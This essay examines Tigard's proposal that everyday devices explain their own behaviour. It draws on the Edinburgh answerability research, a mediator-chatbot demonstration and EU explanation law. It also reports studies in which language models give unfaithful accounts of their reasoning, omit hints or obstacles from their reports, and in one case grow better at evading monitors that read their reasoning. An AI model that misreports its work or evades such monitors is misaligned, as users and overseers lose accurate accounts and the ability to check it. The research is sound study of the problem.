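A device can mislead people without being conscious of anything, even if Kropf is right that ethical considerations and technical limitations rule out conscious deception by care robots. Tigard raises this objection himself, saying that if devices become better at deceiving people, some users may end up "further severed" from the world, with less understanding, autonomy and involvement in decisions.

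Tigard grants that answerable devices might be dangerous for some users, but replies that designers could keep machine responses recognizably different from human ones to help protect people from deception.

A discernible difference would help against one kind of deception, in which people mistake a machine for a person or think it has feelings. An assistant with an obviously artificial voice that never claims to be sorry is less likely to mislead its users about what it is. But it can still give them a false explanation. Suppose a record label paid for a song to appear in a music app, and the app tells the listener in a robotic voice that he seemed to like similar music in the past. He knows he is dealing with a machine and still comes away with a false belief about why he heard the song. The answer could mislead him even if it were true, because his taste and the payment might both have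 played a part and the app mentioned only his taste.

This could leave him worse off than having no answer. Without one, he would at least know that he didn't know the reason. If he believes that his taste determined the choice, he may spend weeks skipping some songs and liking others to change what he hears, while the label's money keeps the same band in his playlist.

A bad justification can also discourage people from acting. The woman who hears that she sleeps better with the lights down may leave them down when she would otherwise have turned them up and read. This is useful to her if the claim is true, but if it is false, she has given up her reading for nothing. A device that gave no explanation would have left her to decide for herself.

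Tigard's reply also creates a problem for his own argument. The more a machine's answers differ from a person's, the less reason we have to expect them to satisfy people in the same way. He should probably accept this. A device could report what caused its behaviour, including any payment, and leave apologies to people who can mean them. Somebody would still have to check that the reports were true, and the user usually can't do that herself.

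## Do people want answers from machines, and are the answers true?

Tigard wanted researchers to measure whether devices that answer questions help their users, and he assumed the technology would keep improving. Since then, a team in Edinburgh has asked people what answers they want from automated systems, and other researchers have tested whether language models describe their own behaviour correctly.

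### What people will accept

The University of Edinburgh project Making Systems Answer brought together philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists to study how organisations could answer for what their automated systems do. Vallor and Vierkant were on the team. Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues describe the project's design and some early findings in *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*. They cite Tigard's paper for the question of how far a system can satisfy demands for answers when nothing in its software is a moral agent.

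The team began with 12 scoping conversations with people such as chief executives, auditors and clinicians, four each in health, finance and government. It then held 13 interviews (five in health, three in finance and five in government) about the answers people need before they will trust a system. Four focus groups of eight people, one for each sector and one for the public, discussed concrete examples.

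The tentative finding closest to Tigard's proposal is that people will accept answers from a system when little is at stake, as long as the answers are accurate, dialogic and concise. "Accurate" includes being clear about how accurate the system can be. "Dialogic" means that people can ask follow-up questions, which they especially want to do at first to find out how much information the system has. This finding fits Tigard's decision to limit his proposal to everyday devices. His care assistant, which takes follow-up questions about the lights, would also suit these people.

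People also wanted to know how a system works and who else relies on it. The second question mattered more in health than elsewhere. Patients might ask whether their clinician uses the system often, or whether other patients like them depend on it. A device with information only about what caused its latest action couldn't answer these questions about other people.

Two members of the team published a fuller analysis of the focus groups in 2025. They found that answers help in some contexts, and that people deciding whether to trust a system often need to hear what it will do in future and how the organisation's values influence it. A care assistant could tell its owner when the lights will dim tomorrow, but it is much less able to tell her what the manufacturer will change in next year's update, or whether the manufacturer cares more about her sleep or her electricity bill. Professionals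 and members of the public also disagreed about what counts as harm, so a company that prepares answers only for the harms it recognises may have no answer for some of the people who complain.

This is useful but limited evidence for Tigard. Only eight of the focus-group participants represented the public, and the participants were discussing examples rather than living with a device that answered them. Their views support his claim that people want answers, at least in some settings, but the focus groups did not test his prediction that such devices would reduce severance.

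Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023), in *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, cite earlier studies which found that people who receive an explanation of an automated decision are more likely to feel adequately informed about it. They also cite evidence that people value a chance to challenge the decision and to give the system new information. But a false explanation can also make someone feel well informed.

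### A chatbot that calls in humans

The Edinburgh team also built a prototype, which Keküllüoğlu and colleagues call a mediator agent. They demonstrate it on the real case of Kathryn, who has endometriosis and was receiving opioids during a hospital stay. One day a staff member told her she would get no more, and gave no further explanation. The hospital used an automated system that estimates a patient's risk of addiction from factors such as the number of prescriptions and pharmacies visited. Kathryn later discovered her record included opioids for her sick dogs, which had raised her score.

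It was hard to say who owed her an answer, because the hospital was using another company's product, and that company received data from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers. The mediator agent is meant to give someone in this position a single place to start. Its conversation has three stages.

The first is explanation. In the demonstration, Kathryn asks the hospital's chatbot why her treatment stopped, and it gives her a reason from the hospital's knowledge base. She can also ask what her risk score means and how the system calculated it. If the chatbot has no reason on file, it passes the question to the organisation, which might have to consult the developers. When Kathryn disputes the information about her prescriptions, the chatbot connects her to a human representative.

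At the second stage, action update, she asks the hospital to change its decision. The hospital confirms the mistake and restarts her treatment. The chatbot helps the two sides talk, but she and the hospital make the decision. An organisation might refuse because a change would cost too much. Sometimes a change would come too late to help, as when a bank's software has already failed to detect a fraud.

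The conversation can then move to the third stage, remedy. A remedy might be money, a promise to change the algorithm so that it doesn't harm others in the same way, or both. Kathryn asks for a remedy and accepts what the hospital offers.

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues wrote this example themselves, including the hospital's cooperation, so it shows that the stages fit together but not how often a real hospital would admit a mistake. They planned simulations with other kinds of users and harms, and workshops with companies.

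Tigard's music app explains a song that it chose itself, whereas the mediator didn't score Kathryn or stop her treatment. The mediator is a proxy, which is what Tigard objected to in Coeckelbergh's solution. Kathryn has little reason to mind. Even if the scoring software could tell her directly, and accurately, that she had too many opioid prescriptions, she would still need somebody to look at the record, see that some of the prescriptions were for dogs, and give her the medication.

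Tigard never claimed that a direct answer from the software would be enough for Kathryn. But both designs depend on the reason given being correct. If the chatbot had told her that she visited too many pharmacies, she might have spent her time disputing that while the dogs' prescriptions stayed on her record.

### How well do models explain themselves?

The hospital's chatbot uses reasons people have stored for it. Today's general-purpose assistants can compose an explanation for almost anything they do, whether or not anyone has recorded the real cause. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what produced the output.

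Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of a model's explanation that doesn't match its computation. Researchers traced part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way to do the arithmetic.

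Claude's explanation is a good justification, because anyone who follows it can confirm that the sum is 95, but it is a false account of what happened inside the model.

In another test, researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. It sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they could find no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led there. The researchers could catch this only with special tools, and the owner of a music app can't do anything similar. Even with the tools, they captured only a fraction of the computation and needed a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words.

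Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside a model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether the reasoning it wrote before answering acknowledges the hint. This resembles the sponsored song, since the researchers know about an influence that the explanation might leave out. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

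In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports those figures and extends the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Models changed their answers to match the hint in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do consistently better.

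Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. He thinks his more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement probably explain the difference. The scoring method also made a large difference. When he used keyword matching first and a panel of three models for the unclear cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. For hints that attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many of the models evidently mentioned the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion had determined their answer.

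The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for hints claiming that the model had chosen a certain answer in a previous conversation. This would be a problem for personal assistants, which are supposed to use previous conversations. However, that hint changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs, and Young ran each question once with the hint and once without it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs to identical inputs. Young chose settings that reduce this variation, but some of the 650 changes may still have been due to chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

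*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more general objection. It argues that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on it. The experiments used three fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in larger ones. But the objection is a good reason not to read 69.7% as the share of explanations that are true.

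Most users read the final answer, not the reasoning, and Young's results look much worse for answers. By a rough count of keywords, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only about 28.6% of the time in the answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young's suggestion that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement seems too strong, because the models were told to select an answer and weren't asked for their reasons. A closer test of Tigard's proposal would be to ask each model afterwards why it chose its answer.

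The problem persists in the newest models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as that model on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A user who receives a report with such an omission may not know there is anything to ask about.

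Reading a model's reasoning may not be a reliable way to check its answers either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that in some tests Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Can training make the explanations better?

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a model's explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, because language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. This would be a serious obstacle for Tigard, but some recent experiments suggest that models do have some access to these processes.

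*Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would behave if the input were different. The models' behaviour drifted during training while the explanations they were learning from stayed the same. Even so, the models came to describe their own behaviour better than they described the behaviour in their training material. This is hard to explain if they were just repeating what they had learned.

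*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned a decision task and described how it made its decisions. The correlation between its descriptions and its behaviour rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Size seemed to matter, since among the models compared from one family, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to recover the moderate faithfulness it had started with.

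A high correlation does not show why the description is right. A model might have learned the behaviour and the description separately, so that they match now but could differ later. The paper therefore reserves the word "introspection" for descriptions that are accurate and arise because they are true. A care assistant might correctly report that it used its owner's sleep data, but if it would have reported the same thing after using a general rule about old people, its report would not count as introspection.

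*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that some failures of self-explanation may come from current training methods rather than a fundamental limit. Progress will be hard to measure, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers can't observe a model's decision-making directly, so they rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

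### What a false answer does to Tigard's argument

Designers can probably already make devices whose answers satisfy people. But Tigard's prediction that such devices would reduce severance holds only if the answers are also true.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a model optimised for user approval might give the explanations it predicts people will like. A designer who tested such a model by asking users whether they were satisfied would get excellent results, and trying to improve the score could make the explanations less accurate.

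The problem is much smaller for simple devices. If a fixed rule dims the lights at 19:00, the assistant can keep a record of the rule and read it out, and a language model would only have to put the record into a sentence. This is close to what the Edinburgh chatbot does with the hospital's knowledge base. This approach works less well if a neural network chose the time from months of data on the owner's sleep, because the record might show only that the network chose it.

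The most useful question to ask a device like that may be what would have changed the result. The listener wants to know whether he would have heard different music if he had skipped those songs, and he can partly check the answer by skipping some. The training in *Introspective Coupling* aims to produce predictions of this sort. They would strengthen the connection between what he does and what happens more than a fluent story about his tastes would.

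### What the law requires

Tigard thought that demanding reasons for an algorithm's output was mostly hopeless, even where data-protection law was supposed to require them. He cited a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who argued that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no right to an explanation of automated decisions. But the regulation's wording was open to interpretation. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues explain that Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions, and that Article 22 lets them contest some decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

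The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome.

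The words "actually applied" mean that a fluent explanation would not meet the standard if it didn't match what the system did. The court also ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which examines it and decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, which could also affect when people can rely on Article 86, since it covers only those systems.

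Both laws place the duty on organisations, not devices. A bank could use a chatbot to deliver its explanation, but the bank would have to answer for a false one. The laws also cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which leaves out most of what interests Tigard. The listener who wonders about a song almost certainly has no right to an explanation, though a customer who can't get a phone contract may have one.
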